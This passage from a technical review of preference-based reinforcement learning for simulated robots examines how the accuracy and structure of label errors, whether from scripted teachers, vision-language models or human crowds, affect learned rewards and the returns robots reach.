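Accuracy can also be misleading because it doesn't measure how much the rewards differ. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved, for language models, that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly, if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy is likely to produce. The minimum training time depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs. It grows in proportion to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.

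Wrong labels can cause this problem because they shrink the gaps between rewards, even where they leave the order of the rewards unchanged. Razin and colleagues rescaled the rewards before training in their experiments. Rescaling reverses shrinkage that affects all gaps equally, but wrong labels shrink large gaps more, and rescaling doesn't correct that. Their proof covers a different kind of policy training from PEBBLE's, so it doesn't predict how much slower a robot would learn.

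The safety study by Li, Ruan and Geng suggests that the spread of costs matters for robots too. They added a term to the training loss that favours more varied costs. On the navigation task, this raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4, and the robot met its cost limit earlier in training. With ten times the weight on that term, the return fell to 6.5, so more spread is not always better.

### A reward that only guides exploration

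In all the cases so far, the learned function defines good or safe behaviour. It can also play a smaller role, giving hints to a robot that already has a correct but uninformative reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 for each step in which, for example, the door was open, and 0 otherwise. This reward is correct by definition, but it gives the arm no guidance until the arm opens the door by chance.

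Their method fits a model to comparisons of single images and turns its output into a potential Φ, a score between 0 and 0.9 for how promising a state looks. The robot doesn't receive this score as a reward. It receives the change in the score from one step to the next, on top of the task's own reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted sum of the added terms is

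$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ does not depend on the policy, and the method sets the potential of a final state to zero. Using $\Phi$ therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the same policy remains the best however wrong $\Phi$ is.

Potential-based shaping limits the damage. Suppose the model scores the arm's starting position at 0.2 and a position near the door handle at 0.5. If the robot received these scores directly as reward, it could hover near the handle for a 500-step episode and collect about 250 without opening the door. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, it gains 0.3 for approaching the handle, gains nothing for staying there, and loses the 0.3 if it returns to its starting position.

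Müller and Kudenko measured the effect of label accuracy by replacing their usual labeller, a vision-language model, with a program that compared images using the true state of the door and the arm. They flipped its labels at fixed rates and trained 20 times at each rate. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, with a clear benefit at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, the robot tended to learn more slowly at first than it did with the task's own reward alone, because the potential drew it away from the door.

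The robot still learned the task when every label was wrong. A reversed potential can reduce the robot's reward by at most 0.9 for moving to the goal, whereas keeping the door open adds 1 per step. Once random exploration opened the door, the task's own reward outweighed the misleading shaping rewards. Even the runs with wrong labels eventually did better than those without shaping. The researchers suggest that the changing potential made the robot explore more, even if in the wrong direction. The result comes from one task, and the guarantee concerns only which policy is best. If the robot never reaches the goal by chance, misleading shaping rewards can still keep it from learning.

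Müller and Kudenko also tested the more direct use of labels, in which the robot receives the learned score itself as an additional reward. Here the labels came from the vision-language models, whose accuracy they had measured on separate images, and each result is an average of five runs:

| Task | Label accuracy | Learned score added directly to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 55% | about as good as shaping |
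| Press a button | 59% | interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | interfered with learning |
| Turn a stove knob | 70% | interfered with learning |
| Open a microwave | 75% | about as good as shaping |

Training directly on the learned reward worked at 55% accuracy on one task but failed at 70% on another, so accuracy alone did not determine whether this worked. Using the learned reward for shaping gave better results than the task's own reward on all five tasks.

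How much label errors limit performance depends on how the robot uses the learned reward. If that reward is the robot's only objective, errors can change which behaviour scores highest, and more training then makes the robot better at the wrong behaviour. Errors mainly slow learning when the reward only guides exploration, but using it this way requires a separate, reliable test of success, such as whether a door is open. For a task without such a test, like walking with a natural gait, the learned reward also has to define the goal.

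## Does it matter which comparisons are labelled wrongly?

Two labellers with the same accuracy can train robots that behave very differently, because some labelling mistakes do far more harm than others. Labelling a fall as better than a stride teaches the robot the wrong goal, but labelling a slightly slower stride as better than a faster one does little harm.

For example, suppose that a 50-step Walker segment earns a total reward of 42 for a fast stride, 40 for a slow stride and 5 for a fall. Three labellers each compare a fast stride with a fall 50 times and a fast stride with a slow one 50 times. Each makes 30 mistakes, so all three have 70% accuracy:

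| Labeller's mistakes | Fast stride against fall | Fast stride against slow stride | Behaviour with the highest learned reward | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | fast stride | 42 |
| All on the close pairs | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 | slow stride | 40 |
| All on the clear pairs | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | fall | 5 |

The learned reward follows the majority label for each kind of pair. Both majorities stay correct when mistakes are spread evenly, but mistakes concentrated on one kind of pair reverse its majority, and more labels from the same person would not correct it. The share of the reward lost as a result depends on the true gap between the two behaviours. It is about 5% for the second labeller and 88% for the third.

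### Errors that depend on the pair

Li and colleagues mainly studied structured error, where the chance of a mistake depends on the pair. They describe a labeller by a noise function $N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1)$, the probability that the labeller flips the correct label for a given pair. It takes the place of the constant error rate ε, so the errors are uniform if $N$ is the same for every pair. The researchers tested eight structured alternatives:

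| Error type | Where the mistakes fall |
|---|---|
| Distance | segments whose states and actions are numerically close |
| VAE | segments that are close after a neural network has compressed each one into a short code |
| Magnitude | segments that differ in how hard the joints push or, for the robot arm, in how far the hand moves |
| Margin | pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal totals |
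| Distance hybrid, VAE hybrid, magnitude hybrid | pairs that score high on a weighted sum of the named criterion and the margin criterion |
| Adversarial | pairs on which the wrong label best agrees with the current reward model |

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is the network that compresses each segment. For the Walker, it reduces the 1,500 numbers in a segment to 256.

To produce margin errors at a rate of 40%, the program ranks the pairs by how close the reward model's predicted totals are and flips every label in the closest 40%. These errors are the harshest in one respect, because every label among those close pairs is wrong, whereas uniform error at 40% leaves most labels right however close the pairs are. The affected pairs also change during training, because the predictions depend on what the reward model has learned so far.

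The published formula for magnitude errors must be incomplete. For a torque difference of 1, it gives a flip probability of 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the order of the segments. If the order is random, half of all labels would be wrong, yet the experiments used error rates of 10% to 40%. The program may have used the formula only to rank the pairs.

### The same error rate, different returns

Li and colleagues trained RIME, the method that filters out suspect labels, with each error type at four rates and five random seeds. They left out VAE and magnitude hybrid errors on the manipulation tasks. These are the mean returns at 40% error:

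| Error type | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Sweep Into | Hammer | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 309 | 102 | 220 | 972 | 1,238 |
| Distance | 360 | 270 | 89 | 404 | 732 | 548 |
| VAE | 94 | 212 | 130 | – | – | – |
| Magnitude | 271 | 114 | 107 | 1,792 | 2,755 | 2,907 |
| Margin | 113 | 2 | 120 | 37 | 451 | 68 |
| Distance hybrid | 170 | 0.04 | 91 | 170 | 754 | 362 |
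| VAE hybrid | 84 | 251 | 120 | – | – | – |
| Magnitude hybrid | 90 | 79 | 58 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 217 | 26 | 79 | 40 | 444 | 398 |

On the Walker, the return was three times as high with distance errors as with uniform errors. The researchers attribute this to the fact that similar segments usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them distorts the reward function only a little. On the Cheetah, the return was 309 with uniform errors, but only 2 with margin errors and 0.04 with distance hybrid errors, which means that the robot hardly moved forwards in any of the runs with those last two types of error.

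Margin errors can do more harm than distance errors because a pair with similar predicted rewards may not have similar true rewards. Early in training, the reward model may predict almost the same total reward for a fall and a stride. A wrong label on that pair gets a large true difference backwards, and the model's estimates are still too uncertain to counteract the error.

Mislabelling similar segments can also lower the return. On Hammer, the return was 1,378 with distance errors at a rate of 10%. With uniform errors, it was 4,058 at the same rate and 2,391 at 30%. This may be because a small difference in hand position can decide whether the arm grasps the hammer.

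Which type of error does more harm also depends on the task. Magnitude errors did much less harm than uniform errors on Hammer and Button Press at 40% error, but clearly more on the Cheetah. Margin errors cut the Cheetah's return at 30% error from 473 to 182. The Walker's return was higher with margin errors than with uniform ones (498 against 363), but that difference is within the spread between runs.

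Across all six tasks and four error rates, structured errors led to a lower mean return than uniform errors in 114 of 156 comparisons. This count somewhat overstates the evidence, because every structured error type on a given task and rate is compared with the same five uniform runs. If those five happened to go well, all the structured types would look worse by comparison. For the magnitude hybrid, the researchers also tried several weights for each task and rate and kept the one they call optimal. If "optimal" means most damaging, this choice exaggerates the harm.

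Half of the 42 exceptions come from the Walker, where the uniform baseline is in doubt because Cheng and colleagues measured much higher returns for RIME. Their returns at 20%, 30% and 40% uniform error are higher than every structured result on the Walker at the same rates. Whatever lowered the uniform returns in the later experiments probably lowered the structured ones too, so comparing Cheng and colleagues' uniform returns with the later structured returns can't settle the question. But the doubt about the baseline makes the Walker weak evidence that structured errors are sometimes milder than uniform ones.

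### How much of the difference comes from the filter

The largest effects in the table nearly disappear when PEBBLE, which has no filter, learns from the same types of error at the same 40% rate:

| Task and structured error | RIME: uniform | RIME: structured | PEBBLE: uniform | PEBBLE: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, distance | 120 | 360 | 127 | 94 |
| Cheetah, margin | 309 | 2 | 234 | 188 |
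| Cheetah, distance hybrid | 309 | 0.04 | 234 | 280 |
| Hammer, magnitude | 972 | 2,755 | 468 | 396 |
| Button Press, magnitude | 1,238 | 2,907 | 237 | 252 |

The structure of the errors matters here largely because it determines whether RIME's filter works. The filter flags labels that strongly contradict the reward model. A flipped label does so only if the predicted gap between the two segments is large. Margin errors occur where that gap is small, so the filter misses them. Magnitude errors follow a simple pattern, which Li and colleagues suggest makes them easy for RIME to detect.

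On the Cheetah, RIME did far worse than PEBBLE, which does not filter labels. If RIME's filter had only failed to catch the errors, the two methods should have performed about equally well. The model probably learned from the wrong labels first, and the filter then rejected correct labels that contradicted them, but the experiments do not test this directly. Margin errors also depend on the reward model, so the two methods did not receive exactly the same wrong labels.

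Methods without a filter often beat RIME under structured error. The table counts final mean returns over seven structured error types (all but adversarial) and four error rates, 28 cases per task:

| Task | PEBBLE, RUNE or SURF beats RIME | PEBBLE alone beats RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 24 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Walker | 13 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 8 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

Li and colleagues report higher shares, of 94%, 63% and 56%, for a similar comparison. The first column favours the unfiltered methods, since any of three can beat the single filtered one. RIME was still the better choice on the Quadruped, and also against PEBBLE on the Walker. On the Cheetah it was usually the worse choice, and an engineer who doesn't know what kind of mistakes a labeller makes can't tell in advance which case applies.

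The structure of the errors still has some effect without a filter. PEBBLE's return was lower with magnitude hybrid errors than with uniform ones in 11 of 12 cases on the locomotion tasks, but in only 3 of 12 on the manipulation tasks.

### Vision-language models as labellers

The experimenters invented all these error types. To study a real imperfect labeller, Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in both images and text. Given two images and a sentence stating the goal, the model described how the images differed with respect to the goal, then chose one or declined to choose. The researchers measured its error rate against the ground truth, then repeated the training with uniform errors at that rate.

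| Model size (parameters) | CartPole: wrong labels | Return | Return, uniform error | Soccer: wrong labels | Return | Return, uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46% | −201 | −2,237 | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 | 30% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the smallest vision-language model labelled pairs with 54% accuracy, close to chance, yet the cart learned to balance the pole fairly well. With uniform errors at the same rate, it failed completely. The model's mistakes were mostly on images that looked alike, such as poles leaning slightly left and slightly right by the same angle. An accuracy of 54% is equivalent to reliable labels on 8% of the pairs and random labels on the rest. Uniform errors scatter the reliable labels over all the pairs, whereas the model's were probably concentrated on pairs where the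 poles differed most, which is where they are most useful.

At the two lower error rates, the model's labels did worse than labels with uniform errors. The researchers ran the larger models with only one seed, so this may be due to chance. They also report that the cart learned faster with the smallest model than with the larger ones, which may be due to chance for the same reason.

No labeller solved the soccer task, in which a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. Many mistakes were again on similar images, but one of the published examples is more serious because the pair was clear. The ball was already in the goal, and the model misjudged it as out of view. This mistake withholds reward from the state that the robot is supposed to reach.

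*RL-VLM-F* (2024), which introduced this way of labelling, reports that soccer policies trained on labels from an earlier model, Gemini-Pro, performed about as well as those trained on ground-truth labels. For that experiment, the researchers made the robot arm invisible in the images so that it could not distract from the ball. They also sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress on the task. As the difference grew, the model chose correctly more often, and chose wrongly or declined to choose less often. The trend was clearest on CartPole, soccer and opening a drawer.

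Errors can also depend on the order in which two images are shown, which has nothing to do with the robot. Müller and Kudenko showed a small vision-language model every pair of images in both orders, so an unbiased labeller would have chosen the second image half the time. On their four Meta-World tasks, the model chose it in 81% to 94% of cases.

A bias towards the second image does less harm if the program shows each pair in random order. If a labeller ignores the content and picks the second image on some fixed share of pairs, they will be wrong on half of those pairs, whatever the images show. This uniform error pulls the learned values closer together without favouring any behaviour. Without shuffling, the bias could lead the reward model to favour the wrong behaviour. For example, if the program always put the newer image second, the model would learn to prefer whatever the robot had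 done most recently.

### People and close pairs

People also find close pairs hard to judge. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five participants videos of a simulated four-legged robot. A reference video showed the target posture, and two candidate videos showed robots that differed in body height and tilt. Participants picked the candidate closer to the reference or said they couldn't decide. Each participant judged the same 105 pairs.

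The researchers scaled height and tilt to a range from 0 to 1 and measured how far each candidate was from the target:

$$d(\tau)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(|h-h^*|+|\theta-\theta^*|\right)$$

Here $h$ and $\theta$ are the scaled height and tilt, and the star marks the target. The difficulty of a pair depends on the difference between the two clips' distances from the target. For a level robot at the right height and a level one standing 16 cm too high, this difference is 0.28. For a robot 8 cm too high and one 8 cm too low, it is zero, although the two look different. A pair can therefore be hard because the clips look alike, or because they look different but are equally good.

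Participants couldn't decide on about 60% of the pairs in the group that was hardest to tell apart, but they always decided when the difference was above 0.4. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and always right when the difference was above 0.3. If they had been forced to guess on the undecided pairs, their accuracy in the hardest group would have been lower, but still above 62%.

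Only five people judged posture. The formula also gives height and tilt equal weight, while participants could weigh them as they liked, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. But other experiments found the same pattern on other tasks. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) found that people's choices matched the ground-truth reward less often as the difference in return shrank. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for walking, turning a dial and hammering, and found that people also skipped more pairs when the returns were close.

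This makes margin errors a poor model of human errors. Someone who can't tell two clips apart will guess or decline to answer, and guesses are wrong half the time. A person who guesses on the hardest 40% of pairs and labels the rest correctly has an error rate of 20%, but is not more likely to be wrong than right on any pair. The margin teacher gets the hardest pairs wrong every time. The Cheetah's return of 2 is therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction of the return with human labels.

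The scripted teacher in *S-EPOA* is more realistic in this respect. It gives a random label when the returns of the two episodes that the clips come from differ by less than a fraction ε of the recent average return, and a correct label otherwise. If ε = 0.3 and recent episodes average 600, the teacher guesses whenever the two returns are less than 180 apart. The paper calls ε the error rate, but the share of wrong labels depends on how often the returns are that close, so ε = 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the labels are wrong.

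### Choosing questions that people can answer

If mistakes fall mainly on close pairs, they should be more common under disagreement sampling, PEBBLE's usual rule for choosing which pairs to label. Mu and colleagues proved in *S-EPOA* that, under simple assumptions, this rule favours pairs with similar returns.

The reason is that the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose the reward networks' estimates of a gap are typically off by 0.5. If the true gap is zero, their predicted probabilities differ from one half by about 0.12. If the true gap is 5, the same error changes the prediction by only about 0.003, so their predictions nearly match. The proof assumes the networks are equally accurate on all pairs. In practice, their predictions may also differ on unfamiliar behaviour, which can be easy for a person to judge.

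*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) described the problem before PEBBLE existed. Its example is a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely to be right. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would split the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s splits the range at the same point and is much easier to answer.

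They traced the difficulty to a popular selection rule called volume removal, which looks for the answer expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Under this rule, showing the same clip twice counts as an optimal question. They proposed choosing the question $Q$ with the highest information gain instead:

$$H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q\mid \omega,Q)\right]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $q$, measured in bits. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences $\omega$, averaged over the possible preferences. If the two clips are identical, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If half of the possible preferences clearly favour one clip and half clearly favour the other, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the gain is one bit.

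Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from them. The method needs a model of how people answer, and its advantage depends on that model being roughly right.

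When people provide the labels, asking easier questions can raise both label accuracy and return. The method in *CLARIFY* uses earlier answers, including skipped pairs, to learn which segments people can tell apart. Mu and colleagues compared it on the Walker with a method that uses disagreement sampling, running each method three times with 100 human labels per run. Label accuracy was 87% with their method and 67% with disagreement sampling, and the returns were 421 and 266. The higher return may not come from accuracy alone, because the two methods also asked about different behaviour.

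Kadokawa and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-5 as the labeller. On pairs from a standard method, GPT-5 gave no preference for 47% and labelled 62% of the rest correctly, and the robot learned almost nothing about the target posture. On pairs from DAPPER, it gave no preference for 24% and labelled 85% of the rest correctly, and the robot reached the target. DAPPER compares clips from separately trained policies, which differ more than clips from a single policy do. It also rewards each new policy for behaving in ways that are easy to tell apart from earlier policies, so better labels were again not the only difference between the methods.

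However, asking only about the easiest pairs makes learning worse. In *CLARIFY*, picking only the most clearly distinguishable pairs lowered the success rate from 78% to 61% on turning a dial and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into, probably because the selected pairs were too similar to one another. In *DAPPER*, strongly favouring easy pairs let the labeller decide a larger share of the comparisons but made learning less efficient. A robot trained only on comparisons between falls and strides will learn to stay up, but it needs some harder comparisons to learn which stride is better.

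## How often do people agree with the ground-truth reward, and how well do their labels train a robot?

In the experiments below, people's labels matched the ground-truth reward on 40% to 75% of pairs. Uniformly random errors that lower agreement this much often make a robot fail, yet most of the robots trained on these labels learned a usable version of the task. Either people's mistakes were less harmful than random ones, or some of the mismatches were not mistakes.

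Metcalf and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the ground-truth reward on three Walker tasks. Cheng and colleagues had students teach the Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) trained a drone to fly repeated vertical loops. Yang and colleagues checked two existing sets of human labels for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that must turn a pen to a target angle.

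| Task | Labellers | Labels compared with the reward | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | majority of 50 people | 173 pairs from the first round | 71% |
| Walker, walk | majority of 50 people | the same 173 pairs | 75% |
| Walker, run | majority of 50 people | the same 173 pairs | 58% |
| Hopper, backflip | five students, each working alone | 100 labels per training run | about 60% |
| Drone, vertical loops | one person, who also wrote the reward | 924 pairs, ties left out | 60.7% |
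| Pen, recordings of people's demonstrations | people | existing human labels | 40% |
| Pen, demonstrations mixed with an imitating policy | people | existing human labels | 45% |

Five participants did better in the posture experiment with the four-legged robot, choosing correctly in more than 80% of the comparisons where they made a choice. They had a reference video of the exact posture, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their students only that the robot should do backflips. Agreement with the ground-truth reward therefore probably depends on how precisely the experimenters describe the goal, as well as on the labellers' care.

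### A crowd labels the Walker

Metcalf and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 2,033 people from 46 countries. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could pick either clip, call them equal or answer "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded the pairs labeled "cannot tell", at most 27 in a round, and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest.

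An error-free scripted teacher provided the labels for a second set of policies. The table gives normalised returns for both sets. "After one round" means 20,000 steps of training on the first 100 labels. "After the last round" is the average over the final 310,000 steps.

| Task | Match in the first round | After one round: crowd | After one round: scripted | After the last round: crowd | After the last round: scripted |
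|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on crowd labels at first did better than those trained on the scripted teacher's labels, but by the end they did worse. The evidence for the late difference is stronger. Over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, the two kinds of label gave almost the same normalised return: 0.59 for the crowd and 0.60 for the scripted teacher on standing, 0.56 and 0.54 on walking, and 0.40 and 0.42 on running. The evidence for the crowd's early advantage therefore comes from a single set of clips.

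After the last round, the crowd-trained policies reached 64% of the scripted teacher's result on standing and 88% on both walking and running. None of them collapsed by this report's definition. For comparison, linear interpolation between Cheng and colleagues' results at 20% and 30% uniform error puts PEBBLE at about 62% of its error-free return on walking with 1,000 labels and 25% error. The crowd's labels had the same 25% mismatch in the first round but lowered the walking result much less.

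This comparison is rough because the labels' agreement with the ground-truth reward changed from round to round and the learning methods differed. Metcalf and colleagues' reward model also learned from unlabelled experience how the Walker's states follow one another, which could make it depend less on each label.

If careless labelling were the main problem, training on the pairs that people agreed about should have helped. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first round by training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement between labellers, the 100 with the least, and 100 random ones:

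| Task | Least agreement | Random | Most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Walk | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Run | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

Training on the pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on random pairs for standing and walking, and only slightly better results for running. These pairs are probably the easy ones, and a reward model trained only on easy comparisons learns little about finer differences. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task, so agreement between labellers partly indicates how useful a label is.

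### Why the crowd's mismatches did less harm

Ties partly explain the puzzle, because every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. For example, if the crowd had called ties on 20% of the running pairs, a 58% match would mean it was right on 73% of the pairs it decided. A tie also does less harm than a wrong pick, because it pulls the two clips' rewards together instead of reversing their order. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these weaker preferences are why the crowd's labels worked better in the first round.

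Ties matter less in the drone study. They made up 76 of the annotator's 1,000 labels, and counting them as mismatches would lower agreement with the ground-truth reward only from 60.7% to 56.1%.

Many of the crowd's other mismatches were probably on close pairs, where people make most of their mistakes. The first clips came from policies that had only explored, so hardly any showed anything like running. The scripted teacher still had to pick a winner for each pair, however small the difference. On such pairs, its "correct" label gives little information about how to run, so a person who disagrees with it does little damage.

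Taking the majority vote of 50 people also removes nearly all careless slips on clear pairs. If each person is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority picks the wrong clip on fewer than one pair in a thousand. Errors remain on pairs that people can barely tell apart: if each person is right only 55% of the time, the majority is still wrong on about one pair in five. Voting also doesn't correct judgements that most people share but the reward function contradicts.

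The balance between these two kinds of mismatch seems to have shifted during training. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Over the three tasks, it was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. Many early mismatches were therefore close to random. By the end, people agreed with one another much more, but their labels were no longer good enough to train policies that matched the scripted teacher's. Shared judgements that differ from the reward explain this better than carelessness does.

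Metcalf and colleagues explain the late gap differently. They think that once the robot's behaviour is close to the goal, people can't guide it as well as the scripted teacher can, because the remaining differences are hard to see. Both accounts may be true, because if most people overlook the same small fault, they will agree with one another and still contradict the reward.

The vote also required about 100,000 judgements from the crowd per task to produce the 1,000 labels that trained a policy. If one person supplies all 1,000 labels, that person's mistakes will probably remain in the data, so a single labeller will probably do worse than the crowd did.

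### Labellers working alone

For the Hopper experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited five students from unrelated subjects who had no knowledge of robotics. Each student trained one robot with RIME, which filters out suspect labels, and one with PEBBLE, giving each robot 100 labels in rounds of ten. The program shuffled the clips from the two robots together so the students didn't know which method they were labelling for.

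Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a backflip reward that experts had written by hand. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The labelling took about five minutes, or at most three seconds a pair, so some of the mismatches were probably accidental.

But if all of them had been uniform errors, the result would be hard to explain. By the squared rule from the theory, 100 labels at 60% accuracy are worth about four clean ones, or about three by the bits rule. Four comparisons seem far too few to define a backflip. By the same rule, the drone annotator's 924 decided labels are worth about 42 clean ones.

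The labels are more useful if most of the mistakes are on close pairs. A student with 60% accuracy may have known the answer on 20 of 100 pairs and guessed on the other 80. If those 20 were the clearest pairs, such as a flip against a fall, the robot might learn most of what it needs from them. The students may also have had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' reward, in which case many of the "wrong" labels would still have contained information about a slightly different goal.

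RIME's advantage over PEBBLE may mean that some labels contradicted each other, since RIME's filter helps only in that case. If a student had a consistent but unusual taste, the filter would have little to remove. But RIME also starts with a pre-trained reward model, and Cheng and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the filter and the pre-training in the experiment with people.

### Agreement below chance

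The pen labels are the strangest case because they matched the reward less than half the time. Yang and colleagues call them "exceptionally noisy", with noise ratios of 60% and 55%. Random mistakes can't produce a long-run match below 50%. A match of 40% might be bad luck with 100 labels, where it would be two standard errors below chance, but with 1,000 labels it would be more than six standard errors below.

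If the figure isn't bad luck, people preferred the clips with lower reward more often than not, or the comparison counted something else as a contradiction, such as a tie. Taking the figure at face value, a method that followed these labels should have learned roughly the opposite of the task. These are the scores of three methods that learn offline from the recordings and labels:

| Method | Pen, demonstrations | Pen, demonstrations and imitation |
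|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70.2 | 89.0 |
| DPPO, which trains the policy on preferences without a reward model | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| LiRE, which learns a reward from ranked lists of clips | 4.5 | 14.4 |

Two of the three methods learned the task reasonably well, possibly because the recordings contain people's demonstrations. A policy that imitates these demonstrations will often turn the pen correctly, whatever the labels are. Yang and colleagues also list an imitation term in their training settings, but only for the pen tasks. They attribute the failure of the third method, LiRE, to its reliance on comparing the same clip several times.

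Yang and colleagues conclude from their test of random flips on the Quadruped that label quality is the main limit on their method in these tasks. That test can't show that the pen labels were random, and a match of 40% suggests that they weren't. Training on the same recordings with a constant reward, or with every label reversed, would show whether the labels contributed anything.

### Whose error is it?

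A label can contradict the ground-truth reward because the labeller made a mistake, because the reward leaves out something people care about, or because the labeller was judging something other than what the reward measures.

The Walker tasks contain a clear example of a reward that leaves something out. Metcalf and colleagues published still images of what the robots had learned from the crowd. The Walker that was supposed to walk has both feet off the ground in one frame, so it is running. They add that the one that was supposed to run may technically be walking. The suite's reward can't detect such a mix-up. As *Residual Reward Models* sets it out, the walking reward at each step is

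$$r=r_{\text{stand}}\cdot\frac{5\min(v,\,1)+1}{6}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and $r_{\text{stand}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for an upright, raised torso. Any speed above 1 m/s earns the same as 1 m/s, so running counts as perfect walking. A person who marks a running clip down because the task is to walk may therefore get a "wrong" label for following the instructions.

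The running reward has the same form but replaces $\min(v,1)$ with $\min(v/8,1)$, since it asks for 8 m/s. At low speeds, this makes it mostly a score for posture:

| Behaviour | Posture score | Speed | Walking reward | Running reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, fully upright | 1.0 | 0 m/s | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Moving forward, hunched | 0.6 | 0.8 m/s | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The running reward scores standing still higher than moving forward. Someone asked which clip is the better example of running would probably choose a hunched Walker that moves forward over one that stands still, and the comparison would count that choice as an error. Such pairs are likely early in training and may be one reason why running had the lowest match in the first round. It is unknown how many of the mismatches they explain.

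The drone researchers also attribute the disagreement to the reward. Their annotator had written the reward and knew exactly what the task was, but still disagreed with the reward on 363 of 924 decided pairs. A habit of picking one side explains little of this, because the annotator chose the first clip 196 times and the second 167 times in those 363 pairs. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to express as a reward for single steps.

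The paper's own discussion of human limits weakens this argument. An observer sees the drone's path but not its exact rotation rates or energy use, and their judgment can depend on the camera angle. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from things the annotator couldn't see. The experiment also had only one annotator, so we don't know whether other people would have given the same labels.

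In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers taught a simulated arm to open a window, and the screen displayed each clip's total reward above the animation. In one kind of comparison that the researchers illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The volunteers could see the totals, so they are unlikely to have chosen the lower one by mistake. The paper doesn't report how often volunteers disagreed with the reward overall, so this shows only that people sometimes disagree with it on purpose.

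### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People may also be judging how well the robot acts, while the ground-truth label depends only on how much reward it collects. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a model by Knox and colleagues that works this way. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It replaces each step's reward in the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage of the action:

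$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it could collect if it takes action $a$ first. The advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign flipped, and a person who follows this model usually prefers the segment with less regret.

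Suppose a Walker that is already walking earns 1 per step, and one that has fallen needs 50 steps to get up, earning 10 in total on the way. Two clips of 50 steps might look like this:

| Clip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The Walker lies on the ground and gets up as fast as possible | 10 | 0 |
| The Walker walks, then trips and ends on the ground | 45 | 45 |

In the second clip, the Walker falls. It misses 5 points of reward during the clip and will lose another 40 afterwards, while it gets up. This clip still has the higher summed reward, 45 to 10. Someone who judges by regret picks the other clip, and that label may well train the robot better. An experiment on label accuracy would nevertheless count it as a serious error, because the two totals are far apart.

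Metcalf and colleagues told participants to consider only the behaviour visible in the video. That may have discouraged them from thinking about what would happen next, but it wouldn't stop them from blaming the Walker for a fall. The study doesn't test which model describes the crowd better.

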